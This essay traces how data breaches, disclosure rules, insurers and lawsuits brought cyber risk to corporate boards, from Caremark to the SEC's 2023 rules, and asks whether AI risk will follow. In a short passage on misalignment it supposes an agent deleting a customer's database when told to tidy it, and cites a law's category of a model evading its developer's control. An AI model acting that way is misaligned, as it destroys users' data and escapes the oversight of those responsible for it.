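# How cyber risk reached corporate boards and what that predicts for AI risk

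## What does it mean for a risk to reach the board?

A board of directors is the small group of people whom a company's shareholders elect to oversee it on their behalf. A board-level risk, as the term is used here, is one that directors are formally assigned to oversee, regularly hear about and can be blamed for. For a long time, directors gave little thought to network security. Citicorp hired the world's first chief information security officer, Steve Katz, in 1995, and *Cyber Risk and SEC Regulations* (Lux and Mistry, 2024) describes the job in its early days as a technical niche under the head of IT. Data breaches, disclosure rules, insurers and lawsuits brought the subject to the boards of large companies between about 2002 and 2023. Whether the same four pressures will do this for the gravest risks from artificial intelligence (AI) is an open question.

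### Directors, managers and committees

Most of the relevant American law comes from Delaware, the legal home of roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank. The state's corporation statute puts a company's affairs under the management "or under the direction" of its board, and at large companies managers run the business under the board's direction. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery listed the decisions that the law requires directors to approve themselves: mergers, changes in the company's capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the hiring and pay of the chief executive. People below the board make nearly all other decisions, including some that can wreck the company. One of the court's examples was the investment bank Kidder, Peabody, where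 a single trader's phantom trades led to large losses and the senior managers lost their jobs.

The two levels can be far apart. AmSouth, the bank in the Delaware Supreme Court case *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), had about 600 branches and more than 11,600 employees, and seven of its eight sitting directors had never worked there.

Boards divide their work. The full board keeps the largest decisions, and committees of a few directors study particular subjects and report back. Each committee has a charter, a written list of its duties. From 2011 to August 2019, the aircraft maker Boeing had five standing committees, for audit, finance, compensation, special programs, and governance and nominations. The audit committee was the main committee overseeing risk, as it is at many companies, and it covered financial statements, disclosure and compliance. The Delaware Court of Chancery found in *In Re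 The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) that none of the five charters mentioned airplane safety. Six U.S. airlines, by contrast, oversaw safety at board level.

### Four signs that a risk has arrived

The first place to look for evidence that a risk has reached the board is a committee's charter. A general duty to oversee "risk" or "compliance" is weak evidence, since Boeing's audit committee had that duty and never took on airplane safety. For this reason, *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), a memorandum by lawyers at the firm Fried Frank, advises boards to write the specific risk into a committee's charter.

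A risk can also reach the board through scheduled reports. At AmSouth, the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering rules had briefed the board every year for five years, and a committee reviewed the program quarterly. The schedule matters because managers tend to pass on good news when they can choose what to report. At the ice cream maker Blue Bell, managers told the board in September 2014 that a sanitation audit had gone well. According to the shareholders' complaint, they did not mention that the company's tests kept finding listeria, a potentially deadly bacterium.

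A third sign is that the company publicly discloses who oversees the risk. Rules adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023 require public companies to describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cyber risk, as Lux and Mistry explain. Because the company writes this description itself, it is weaker evidence than a charter or a calendar of reports.

Finally, someone senior can lose their job or be sued over the risk. Boeing's board removed Dennis Muilenburg as chairman in October 2019, after two crashes, and he left as chief executive that December. Officers below the board can be sued too. Meson recounts a 2023 case about McDonald's in which the Court of Chancery held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility.

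All four signs measure how much attention a board gives a risk, which doesn't guarantee that the company is safe from it. AmSouth had the reports and the committee but still paid $50 million to settle government investigations.

### The duty of oversight

The fourth sign rests on a legal duty known as the *Caremark* duty, after the 1996 case. Shareholders enforce it through a derivative suit, a lawsuit they bring on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. Any money recovered goes to the company. Because the claim belongs to the company, the board would normally decide whether to pursue it. To bypass the board, shareholders must show at the outset, with specific facts, that it cannot judge the matter impartially. They usually argue that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Much of the litigation is therefore about whether the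 case can proceed.

Before *Caremark*, directors had little legal duty to look for wrongdoing by employees. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to set up a "system of espionage" to catch it. Caremark was a health-care company that pleaded guilty to mail fraud after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Fines and repayments came to about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to monitor the company. Chancellor Allen, the judge, thought their claims extremely weak and approved a settlement of modest governance changes. But he also concluded that directors could no longer simply wait for suspicion to arise, citing federal sentencing guidelines that now punished corporate crime more heavily and rewarded companies that had compliance programs. Directors must try in good faith to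 make sure that a system exists to bring timely information to managers and the board, though the board can decide how detailed the system should be.

Ten years later, in *Stone*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the *Caremark* standard and set out two routes to liability:

1. The directors utterly failed to put any reporting system or controls in place.
2. They had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring warnings ("red flags") that it brought them.

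On either route, the shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Two men had run a Ponzi scheme through accounts at an AmSouth branch in Tennessee, and bank employees failed to file the suspicious activity reports that federal law requires. But the directors had done enough, since the board had approved policies and the bank had a compliance department of nineteen people. The court dismissed the suit, saying the shareholders were trying to equate a bad outcome with bad faith.

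Ordinary carelessness falls well short of this. Directors owe a duty of care, but the Delaware judge Will (2026) said in a speech that this duty concerns process, not results. Judges will not hold directors liable for a foolish decision that they reached through an honest and rational process. Breaching the duty of care requires gross negligence, and even then Delaware lets company charters exempt directors from paying damages. But in *Stone* the court classed bad faith as a breach of the duty of loyalty, which no charter can excuse. Directors are therefore normally safe if they skim the papers and ask too few questions, but they can be held liable if they know that nobody is monitoring a grave legal risk and do nothing about it.

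Allen defended such a high bar on the grounds that judges and juries are poorly placed to second-guess business decisions, and that a harsher rule would scare good people away from boards. But the rule also protects some weak oversight. AmSouth's directors won even though the US Treasury's financial crimes unit had determined that the company's program "lacked adequate board and management oversight".

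A second limit is that Allen wrote of losses that come from breaking the law. A danger that doesn't involve the company breaking the law is a business risk, and courts rarely blame directors for misjudging one. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against the directors of Citigroup, which had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. The same limit was also an obstacle in the later suits about security breaches at the hotel group Marriott and the software company SolarWinds.

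### "Mission critical" risks

For two decades courts threw out nearly all such claims at the first stage. That changed in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell to proceed. The company's tests had found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. In 2015 an outbreak killed three people, and the company recalled every product and laid off over a third of its workforce. The board had no food-safety committee, no regular time set aside for the subject and no rule that managers must report on it. The directors argued that regulators inspected the plants, that employees had safety manuals, and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The court replied that those were things managers did, and that operations come up at every company's board meetings. It held that food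 safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little besides ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort of their own to hear about it.

This requires only effort. The Delaware Supreme Court said explicitly that it was not judging how well a board's system worked, and directors still have wide freedom in designing one.

If the facts the shareholders alleged are true, Boeing's directors failed on both routes. The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The charters did not mention safety, and the company's internal channel for safety complaints had no link to the board. According to Weinstein and colleagues' summary of the ruling, managers took a week after the first crash to notify the directors, then told them that attending the briefing was voluntary. The shareholders knew such details because they had obtained more than 630,000 pages of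 company records, which Delaware law lets shareholders inspect before they sue. When a meeting's minutes did not mention safety, the judge inferred that nobody had discussed it.

These rulings may not have raised the risk much for an ordinary director. Weinstein and colleagues note that the legal test stayed the same and that the facts in each successful case were egregious. But more suits survived the first stage, which is often enough to bring about a settlement.

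Boeing's directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which one of the lead shareholders called the largest settlement of an oversight case in Delaware's history, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). The directors paid none of it. Boeing's insurers paid the full sum to the company under its directors' and officers' insurance, which covers the legal costs and liabilities of the people who run a company. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) puts the cost of the crashes to Boeing at more than $20 billion, so the suit recovered about one percent of the loss. The directors mostly stood to lose time and reputation. That still puts pressure on people who sit on boards for a living, but much less than the phrase "personal liability" suggests.

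### Catastrophic risk and misalignment

Most of what companies mean by AI risk is fairly ordinary: a biased hiring tool, a copyright claim, a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong answer. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an AI system contributes to mass casualties or very large damage. Legislators put numbers on it in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which also obliges AI companies to report on such risks. Their threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does over $1 billion of damage to property. The law covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and the incident must involve such a model doing one of three things:

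- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly. If a model gave bad medical advice to a million people over a year, the total damage might be enormous and still fall outside the definition.

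Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and users did not intend. The California law does not define the word, and the closest item on its list is evading control. Misalignment and catastrophic risk overlap, but either can occur without the other. A software agent that deletes a customer's database when told to tidy it is misaligned but does not cause a catastrophe. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen is doing what its user wants, and the result could be catastrophic.

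It also matters whose board the risk reaches. A developer, such as OpenAI, trains AI models, while a deployer uses them in its own business. (The California law uses "deploy" differently, to mean a developer's release of a model to others.) In a case that Meson cites, US regulators took action against a deployer, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, for failing to properly test and monitor another company's facial recognition system that it used. The safety of its models is about as central to OpenAI as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell, whereas an AI system is just one of many tools that a pharmacy chain buys.

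### Three conditions

A risk can be serious without being on a board's agenda. Airplane safety was serious at Boeing throughout the years when no committee was responsible for it. Three conditions probably have to hold for an outside pressure to put a risk on the agenda, and each can be checked for breaches, disclosure rules, insurers and lawsuits.

The event has to become known beyond the people who handled it. A plane crash always does, but a positive listeria test or an AI model's misbehaviour inside the company that built it might not.

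For a risk to reach the board, its cost has to fall on the company, as Boeing's $20 billion did. But a company cannot lose more than it has, so the larger the disaster, the more of its cost falls on other people.

For a risk to reach the board, someone with power over the board, such as a large shareholder, regulator, insurer or judge, also has to ask about it. One of the shareholders that sued Boeing's directors was a New York State pension fund with more than a million shares. In 2009, federal inspectors found condensation dripping into Blue Bell's ice cream cartons and raised it with the chief executive, who assured them that the company took condensation seriously. According to the complaint, none of this came before Blue Bell's board.

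## What did the large data breaches change for directors?

Before 2013, most boards of large American companies left computer security to their managers. The best evidence comes from a series of surveys begun by CyLab, the cybersecurity research institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The first surveyed 703 people, mostly independent directors of companies listed in the US. Only 36 percent said their boards were directly involved in overseeing information security, according to the university's *Study looks at way US boards and CEOs manage risk* (2008). Just 8 percent said their boards had a risk committee separate from the audit committee, so any directors who did discuss security probably had to divide their time between it and the company's accounts.

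The second survey, in 2010, covered 66 directors and senior executives at Fortune 100 companies. None of them named better computer and data security as a top priority for the board, according to *Study finds company leaders lack privacy involvement*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sixty-one percent had not reviewed or approved the annual budget for privacy and security, compared with 40 percent in 2008. The two groups of respondents were too different to show that boards had become laxer, but there was no sign of improvement. A third survey, in 2012, found that 33 percent of boards were actively governing computer security, about the same as four years earlier.

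### TJX and Heartland

Two of the largest thefts of card data on record had come to light by early 2009. TJX, the owner of the discount clothing chain T.J. Maxx, disclosed in early 2007 that hackers had taken at least 45.7 million card numbers. In January 2009 Heartland Payment Systems, which handled card payments for shops and restaurants, announced that it had also been breached. Albert Gonzalez took part in both thefts, and US prosecutors charged him with stealing more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and other companies.

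Neither breach gave directors elsewhere much reason to worry. TJX's sales rose in the year after its announcement. Heartland's shares lost more than half their value within weeks, but this was during a financial crisis, and few consumers had heard of the company. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, stayed in the job for years. Gonzalez went to prison for 20 years. A director at another company could easily have seen both cases as solved crimes with no lesson for the board.

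### Target

The breach that directors noticed was at Target, a retailer with almost 1,800 stores in the United States. The fullest early account is *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff compiled from press reports and outside experts' analyses. The thieves apparently got in with a login stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that billed Target electronically. They then put malicious software on the tills that copied card details as customers paid.

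Between November 27 and December 18, 2013, hackers stole the details of about 40 million credit and debit cards from Target. They also took names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses for up to 70 million customers. The often-quoted total of 110 million victims is correct only if nobody was in both groups.

Target had spent heavily on defenses. In September 2013, an assessor certified that it met the card industry's security standard. Its intrusion-detection software later flagged the thieves' programs as they installed them, but the security team didn't act on the alarms and had not allowed the software to delete such programs automatically. Target's executives testified that they didn't know about the breach until the US Department of Justice contacted them on December 12. Brian Krebs, an independent journalist, broke the story on December 18, and Target confirmed it the next day,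 in the last week of Christmas shopping.

The direct cost of Target's breach was smaller than the publicity suggested. In its annual report, Target (2017) put the total at $292 million. Insurers paid $90 million of that, leaving Target with $202 million. In June 2014, Target lost more than that, $285 million, by paying off some of its bonds early. The $202 million excludes lost sales, though, and the breach drove some shoppers away.

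#### Who lost their job

Beth Jacob, Target's chief information officer, resigned in March 2014. On May 5 Gregg Steinhafel, who had worked at Target for 35 years, stepped down as chairman, president and chief executive. The breach was only one of the reasons given, though many people remember his departure as the first time a data breach brought down the head of a large company. The board's statement (Target, 2014) praised Steinhafel for leading the response to the breach and holding himself personally accountable, but it also mentioned the company's troubled expansion into Canada. *Target CEO is out following credit card breach; stock drops* (MPR News, 2014) attributed his departure to both. Within a year Target had decided to leave Canada. It is impossible to know whether Steinhafel would have kept his job if Target had faced only one of these problems.

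#### The vote against the directors

The attempt to remove directors was more clearly about the breach. Most large investors own shares in too many companies to study every board election, so they pay proxy advisers to recommend how to vote. In May 2014 one of the largest advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), recommended voting against seven of Target's ten directors. All seven sat on the audit committee or the corporate responsibility committee, whose duties included assessing risk and overseeing risks to the company's reputation. ISS argued that these directors should have watched more closely for theft because Target held so much card data. It also pointed out that Target's shares had fallen by about 11 percent since the breach became public, a loss of $4.2 billion, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Most of Target's board should go, proxy adviser recommends* (2014).

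Glass Lewis, a rival adviser, disagreed with ISS. It saw too little evidence that the board had been negligent and wanted to wait for the investigations, though it opposed two of the directors for unrelated reasons. In *Target's Directors Re-Elected Despite ISS Recommendation* (2014), the law firm Jones Day accused ISS of assuming that a bad event proves bad oversight. ISS had not seen what the directors were told or what they discussed. Target could point to more than 300 information security employees and a monitoring center staffed around the clock.

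None of the people arguing in public knew whether Target's directors had asked for regular reports on security and read them, which was what mattered. Jones Day was right that ISS couldn't know what had happened in the boardroom. But the size of Target's security department didn't show that its directors were doing their job, just as Blue Bell's safety manuals didn't show that Blue Bell's directors were doing theirs.

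Shareholders re-elected all ten directors on June 11, according to Target's (2014) certified results. But the seven whom ISS opposed received an average of 75 percent of the votes, against about 96 percent for the other three. James Johnson, the lead independent director, received only 62.9 percent. Those low votes were embarrassing, because directors of large companies usually win with well over 90 percent. They may mostly reflect ISS's influence, since many investors may have followed its advice without forming their own view on computer security. David Larcker, a Stanford business professor, had told the Star Tribune that an ISS recommendation could move a vote by 20 to 30 percent, and the gap between the two groups of directors was 21 points.

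No Target director lost a seat or was made to pay. Shareholders sued, but a special committee appointed by the board investigated for 21 months and decided that the company should not pursue the claims (*Memorandum of Law of the Special Litigation Committee*, 2016).

#### A committee for security

The breach did change how Target's board assigned responsibility for risk. In May 2014 Target said that because of the attack the board was re-examining its whole structure for overseeing risk. Target's *Proxy Statement and Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2015), sent to shareholders before the annual vote, describes the result. In January 2015 the corporate responsibility committee became the Corporate Risk & Responsibility Committee, and its list of risks now included "information security and technology". Assigning a risk to a specific committee in this way is the first of the four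 signs that the risk has reached the board.

ISS had wanted shareholders to vote out four of the five directors who sat on that committee in 2015. The committee had met three times in the previous financial year, while the audit committee had met seven times. The breach put security on the board's agenda, but largely the same directors were responsible for overseeing it.

### What other boards did

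The clearest sign of a wider change is the 2015 survey in the CyLab series, run by Jody Westby, the lawyer who led the first one. Business Insurance reported that 63 percent of boards in the survey were actively addressing and governing computer security, up from 33 percent in 2012. Half of the respondents had boards that at least occasionally reviewed and approved the security and privacy budget, up from 41 percent.

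Westby attributed the change to the events that began with the Target breach, including the failed campaign against Target's directors and the lawsuits against them. Other directors realized they could be next. "Much of it is self-interest," Westby said, and saw nothing wrong with that.

That is plausible, but the survey can't prove it. Only 121 people answered, and people who fill in a survey on cybersecurity probably care about it more than most. Westby also ran a consulting firm that advised companies on cyber risk, so the firm stood to benefit if boards took more interest. Other pressures grew in the same three years, as regulators asked for more disclosure and insurers sold more cyber policies. Still, the share of boards paying attention barely moved between 2008 and 2012, then nearly doubled. Even if the true rise was only half as large, something changed after 2012. The smaller rise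 in budget reviews suggests that many boards had started to hear about security without taking more control over what the company spent on it.

### Equifax

The Equifax breach showed that a chief executive could lose the job within weeks. Equifax is a credit bureau, which collects financial records on most American adults and sells reports on them to lenders. In September 2017 it announced that hackers had taken personal data, including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, on what turned out to be about 147 million people. The hackers got in through a flaw in widely used web software, and a fix for it had been available since March. Equifax discovered the intrusion at the end of July and took about six weeks to tell the public.

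Equifax's chief information officer and chief security officer left about a week after the announcement. Richard Smith, the chief executive, left on September 26 and repeatedly apologized to committees of Congress in early October. The shares lost about a third of their value in the first days but recovered within about two years.

Most of the people whose data Equifax lost were not its customers. An angry Target shopper could go to Walmart, but nobody can choose to leave a credit bureau, and lenders still needed Equifax's reports. Much of the pressure therefore had to come from government. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and nearly all the states. Target's board had chosen to have a committee oversee security, but the FTC required Equifax's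 board, or one of its committees, to certify every year that the company was complying with the FTC's order.

### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 criminals got into its network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. They locked up its business computers with ransomware, software that makes files unusable until the victim pays. Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed shut for five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of gas stations ran out of fuel. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Department of Justice later recovered roughly half of it.

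The attack on Colonial Pipeline showed boards that cybersecurity was also a problem for companies without much customer data, which the Target breach had not shown. As a pipeline operator, Colonial held very little customer data, but it lost its ability to operate, and almost every large company depends on computers to operate. Colonial was also privately owned, so it had no public share price to fall and no annual vote for ISS to influence. The outside pressure came from a Senate hearing and from the Transportation Security Administration, which issued its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines within weeks.

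### What breaches cost shareholders

The Target and Equifax breaches are famous because they went so badly, which makes them a poor guide to the average breach. The most useful study of many breaches is *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021). It measures how far each listed company's shares moved around the announcement of an attack, beyond what the movement of the whole market would predict.

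They begin with a theoretical argument. If everyone already knows how likely a company is to be attacked, and one attack doesn't make another more likely, then a successful attack is just bad luck. The company pays to clean up, its value falls by about that amount, and it has no reason to change how it runs itself unless it is short of money. If the shares fall by much more than the cost of the cleanup, investors must have learned something, perhaps that the company was more exposed than they had thought or that its customers would leave.

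When thieves took personal financial information, companies lost much more in market value than they did in direct costs. By ISS's count, Target's loss was $4.2 billion, about twenty times its net cost from the breach. The breach can't explain all of that loss, because ISS counted over five months in which investors were also losing patience with Target's Canadian business.

An earlier version of the research, *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018), concluded that attacks hurt companies when they exposed consumers' financial information but otherwise seemed to have little effect. Even in the harmful cases, the average loss was about 1 percent of the company's market value, and a large company's shares can easily move that much on an ordinary day. A director who cared only about the share price could reasonably have decided that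 most breaches weren't worth much of the board's time.

Kamiya and colleagues found that boards still responded to attacks by cutting the chief executive's bonus as a share of total pay, reducing managers' incentives to take risks and strengthening risk management. They argue that an attack makes directors think the company is more exposed than they had believed, which leaves them less willing to take risks. A smaller bonus share is a mild punishment compared with what happened to Steinhafel and Smith, but it is probably closer to what most chief executives could expect.

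### Why directors noticed

Boards came to take breaches seriously even though most cost shareholders little, partly because the large ones were unusually easy to see and understand.

Tens of millions of people learned that they were victims of the large breaches when they had to replace a card or got a letter saying that a company had lost their data. Some of them were journalists, members of Congress and directors of other companies. State laws that required companies to notify the people affected were a major reason they found out.

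Companies also found it hard to keep the thefts quiet. Card thieves usually have to sell the numbers they steal, and the numbers from Target were on sale in online shops that advertised each new batch. Banks can then trace the fraud to its source by checking where all the affected cards had been used. At Target, the news came from the Justice Department and a journalist before the security team had understood its own alarms. Equifax discovered its breach itself, but discovery by outsiders made directors look worse, because a board that learns of a disaster that way can't easily claim it had a working system of reports.

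The losses could also be counted, in figures such as forty million cards for a headline or $292 million for an annual report. A proxy adviser or a senator could quote these figures without knowing anything about computers, even though they measure harm poorly. Banks usually refund fraudulent charges, and a stolen Social Security number may never be misused.

The TJX and Heartland breaches had most of these features, and boards hardly reacted. But Target was followed by a similar breach. In September 2014 the hardware chain Home Depot announced that thieves had taken about 56 million card numbers, again by using a supplier's login and putting malicious software on the tills. The directors of any large retailer could now see that the same thing might happen to them, and they had just watched ISS try to remove most of the board of a similar company.

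Other thefts gave boards much less reason to act. When a hacker copies a manufacturer's designs, customers get no notice, and the thief has every reason to keep quiet. The company may never find out, and if it does, it can only guess at what the designs were worth. Yet over ten years, the theft could cost shareholders far more than a batch of stolen card numbers.

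## How did disclosure rules make cyber incidents the board's business?

Companies that lost customers' data could once keep quiet about it, and many probably did. Disclosure rules took away that choice in stages. The earliest required companies to tell the victims, and later ones required them to tell investors and describe what the board was doing about the risk. Some regulators have since given the board duties of its own.

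### California's notification law

In April 2002 hackers broke into a California state data center that held payroll records for about 265,000 state employees, including some legislators. The state took weeks to tell them. Later that year the legislature passed Senate Bill 1386, the first state law of its kind. From July 2003, any business operating in California had to notify residents promptly if it had reason to believe that someone had taken their unencrypted personal information. The law defined personal information as a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or an account or card number with its access code.

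California's law became famous in 2005 because of ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records. Criminals had posed as legitimate businesses to open accounts with it. ChoicePoint first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, since only California required it to. Officials in other states then asked about their own residents, and the company ended up notifying about 145,000 people across the country. Dozens of states copied California's law, and in 2018 Alabama became the last of the fifty to pass one.

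SB 1386 gave injured customers a right to sue for damages. Its requirement that companies tell customers about breaches probably mattered more, because people can't sue over a breach they don't know about. But the law placed no duty on directors and covered only personal data.

### The SEC's guidance

Investors had no equivalent of the letter to customers. In October 2011, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on what listed companies should tell them about cybersecurity. The staff acknowledged that no existing rule mentioned cybersecurity but said several general rules could apply to it. For instance, a company must warn investors of the main dangers it faces, and these warnings (known as risk factors) might have to include hacking. The guidance created no new legal duty and covered the company's disclosures rather than its board.

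A company could warn investors about cyber risk and still mislead them. In December 2014, Yahoo's security team learned that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts. For almost two years, Yahoo warned in its filings only that breaches might happen. It disclosed the theft in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon, and Verizon cut the price by $350 million. In 2018, Yahoo's successor company paid the SEC a $35 million penalty.

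Luis Aguilar, one of the SEC's five commissioners, addressed directors' responsibility for cybersecurity in a speech at the New York Stock Exchange on June 10, 2014, the day before Target's shareholders voted on its board. He said directors who ignored or played down that responsibility did so "at their own peril". He suggested that they compare their company's defenses with a framework the US government's standards agency had just published, and consider whether the board knew enough to oversee cybersecurity. The speech had no legal force, but corporate lawyers quoted it to their clients for years.

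In February 2018 the SEC's commissioners issued their own guidance, which carried more weight than the staff's. Since 2010, SEC rules had required companies to describe the board's role in overseeing risk. The commissioners now said that if cyber risk was material to a company, this description should cover how the board oversaw it. They also warned insiders not to trade their company's shares between the discovery of a breach and its announcement, as an Equifax manager had done the year before.

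### The 2023 rules

Even after this, companies varied widely in how much they disclosed and where. The SEC (2023) concluded that they were still telling investors too little, while attacks were becoming more common and more expensive. In July 2023 it adopted binding rules by three votes to two (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies*, 2023). Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, compared losing millions of files to losing a factory in a fire, since either could matter to investors and so should be reported (quoted in Cooley, 2023).

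#### Reporting an incident

Listed companies use Form 8-K to tell investors about important events between their regular reports. A new part of the form, Item 1.05, requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. If it doesn't know some of these details yet, it must amend the report later.

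The test of materiality comes from a 1976 Supreme Court case, *TSC Industries v. Northway*. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely want to know it before deciding whether to buy or sell the company's shares. The test sets no dollar threshold. The SEC expects companies to consider the immediate cost of an incident, the damage to their reputation and customer relationships, and the chance of lawsuits.

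Suppose a listed company that makes car seats has annual sales of $1 billion (about $4 million per working day) and an annual profit of $50 million. On Monday, ransomware stops its factories. By Tuesday, the engineers expect to restart within two days and make up the lost output with overtime. Outside specialists will cost $1 million, or 2 percent of the year's profit. The company's lawyers could reasonably decide that the attack isn't material, in which case the company would file nothing.

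On Friday the engineers find that the backups are damaged too, and that the factories will be shut for fifteen working days. The carmakers will buy their seats elsewhere in the meantime, so the company stands to lose $60 million in sales. If every lost dollar of sales reduces profit by 40 cents, profit will fall by $24 million, almost half the year's total. A reasonable investor would want to know that. If the managers decide on Friday that the incident is material, the company has until the following Thursday to file.

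The answer could be the same even if the factories had never stopped. If the thieves had copied a carmaker's secret plans for a new model, the immediate cost might be small. But the carmaker might take its business elsewhere, and investors would also care about losing a customer that accounts for a third of sales.

The four days run from the company's decision, so managers might be tempted to delay it. The rules therefore require a company to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. For example, the SEC said that if a board committee makes the decision, the company can't deliberately postpone the committee's meeting to gain time. The rules don't require the board to decide, but a company that may soon have to announce an attack to the whole market is likely to tell its directors first.

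Materiality is a test of what matters to investors, so harm to other people counts only if it is likely to hurt the company too. In July 2024 AT&T disclosed that hackers had taken records of the calls and texts of nearly all its mobile customers. It said it did not expect the theft to materially affect its finances, which was quite believable for a company of its size.

#### Describing the board's role

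The other half of the rules, Item 106, applies to the annual report. A company must describe how its board oversees cyber risk, which committee is responsible (if there is one) and how that committee learns about the risk. It must also describe what managers do about the risk, including whether they report on it to the board.

The SEC's rule requires companies only to describe how they handle cyber risk. The SEC's summary refers to a company's processes for managing the risk, "if any", so a company could in theory comply by admitting that it has none, but few boards would want to publish that. Whoever drafts the disclosure each year must find out which directors are responsible for the risk and who reports to them. If no director is responsible, it's easier to assign the job to a committee than to explain to shareholders why no one has it.

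The SEC proposed requiring companies to disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise, but dropped this after its own Investor Advisory Committee and others objected. It accepted that managers do most of the practical work, and that directors with general experience of overseeing risk can often supervise them well enough. Some also worried that companies would compete for the few qualified people or appoint a token specialist. The SEC was probably right that one expert doesn't make a board competent. But without the requirement, investors have a harder time telling whether any director would understand bad news about cybersecurity.

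### Rules that give the board duties

New York's Department of Financial Services told boards more directly what to do. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, took effect in March 2017 and applies to banks, insurers and other companies that it licenses. The original version required each company's chief information security officer to report to the board in writing at least once a year, and it required an annual certification of compliance. Since November 2024, an amended version has required the board to oversee cyber risk, understand it well enough to do so, regularly review managers' reports and confirm that managers have devoted enough resources to security.

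The department can enforce this with fines. In 2022 Carnival, the cruise company, agreed to pay it $5 million after a series of breaches, partly because the company had wrongly certified that it was complying. (The department had authority over Carnival because the company held licenses to sell insurance in New York.)

The European Union has two similar laws. The NIS2 directive covers medium and large organizations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport and health. Their management bodies must approve and oversee security measures and take training, and members can be held liable if the organization breaks these rules. For the most important organizations, fines can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can seek to suspend a chief executive temporarily if other measures fail. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied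 to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025 and gives the management body final responsibility for managing risks from the firm's technology.

These laws go well beyond the *Caremark* duty, under which a Delaware director can be held liable only for knowingly neglecting the job. A director in Europe may break the rules just by skipping the required training. But it is too early to know how strictly authorities will enforce these laws. NIS2 works through national laws, and in November 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the EU's 27 members for failing to pass theirs in full.

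### Reports that only the government sees

In March 2022, ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Companies in sectors such as energy, water and health care will have to report serious incidents and ransom payments to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA can use the reports to warn other likely targets, but it must remove the names before publishing them.

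The law has no effect on companies until CISA finishes the detailed rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024 that would cover an estimated 316,244 organizations (PwC, *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*). Many commenters asked for a narrower rule. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, then held more public meetings in June 2026 (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

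The main rules on reporting incidents differ in who learns about them:

| Rule | Who must be told | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, Item 1.05 | Investors | Four business days after the company judges the incident material | Yes |
| Part 500 | New York's financial regulator | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | No |
| NIS2 | National authorities | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours | Not usually |
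| DORA | Financial regulators | Four hours after the firm classes the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | No |
| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | CISA | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | No |

A confidential report can help the authorities stop an attack from spreading, but it does little to embarrass directors, because shareholders, customers and journalists never see it. Regulators can still put pressure on a board in private if they choose to.

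### Did disclosure change anything?

The best-known study of notification laws is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti. States passed these laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft in states that had just passed one with changes in states that hadn't. They measured identity theft using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent.

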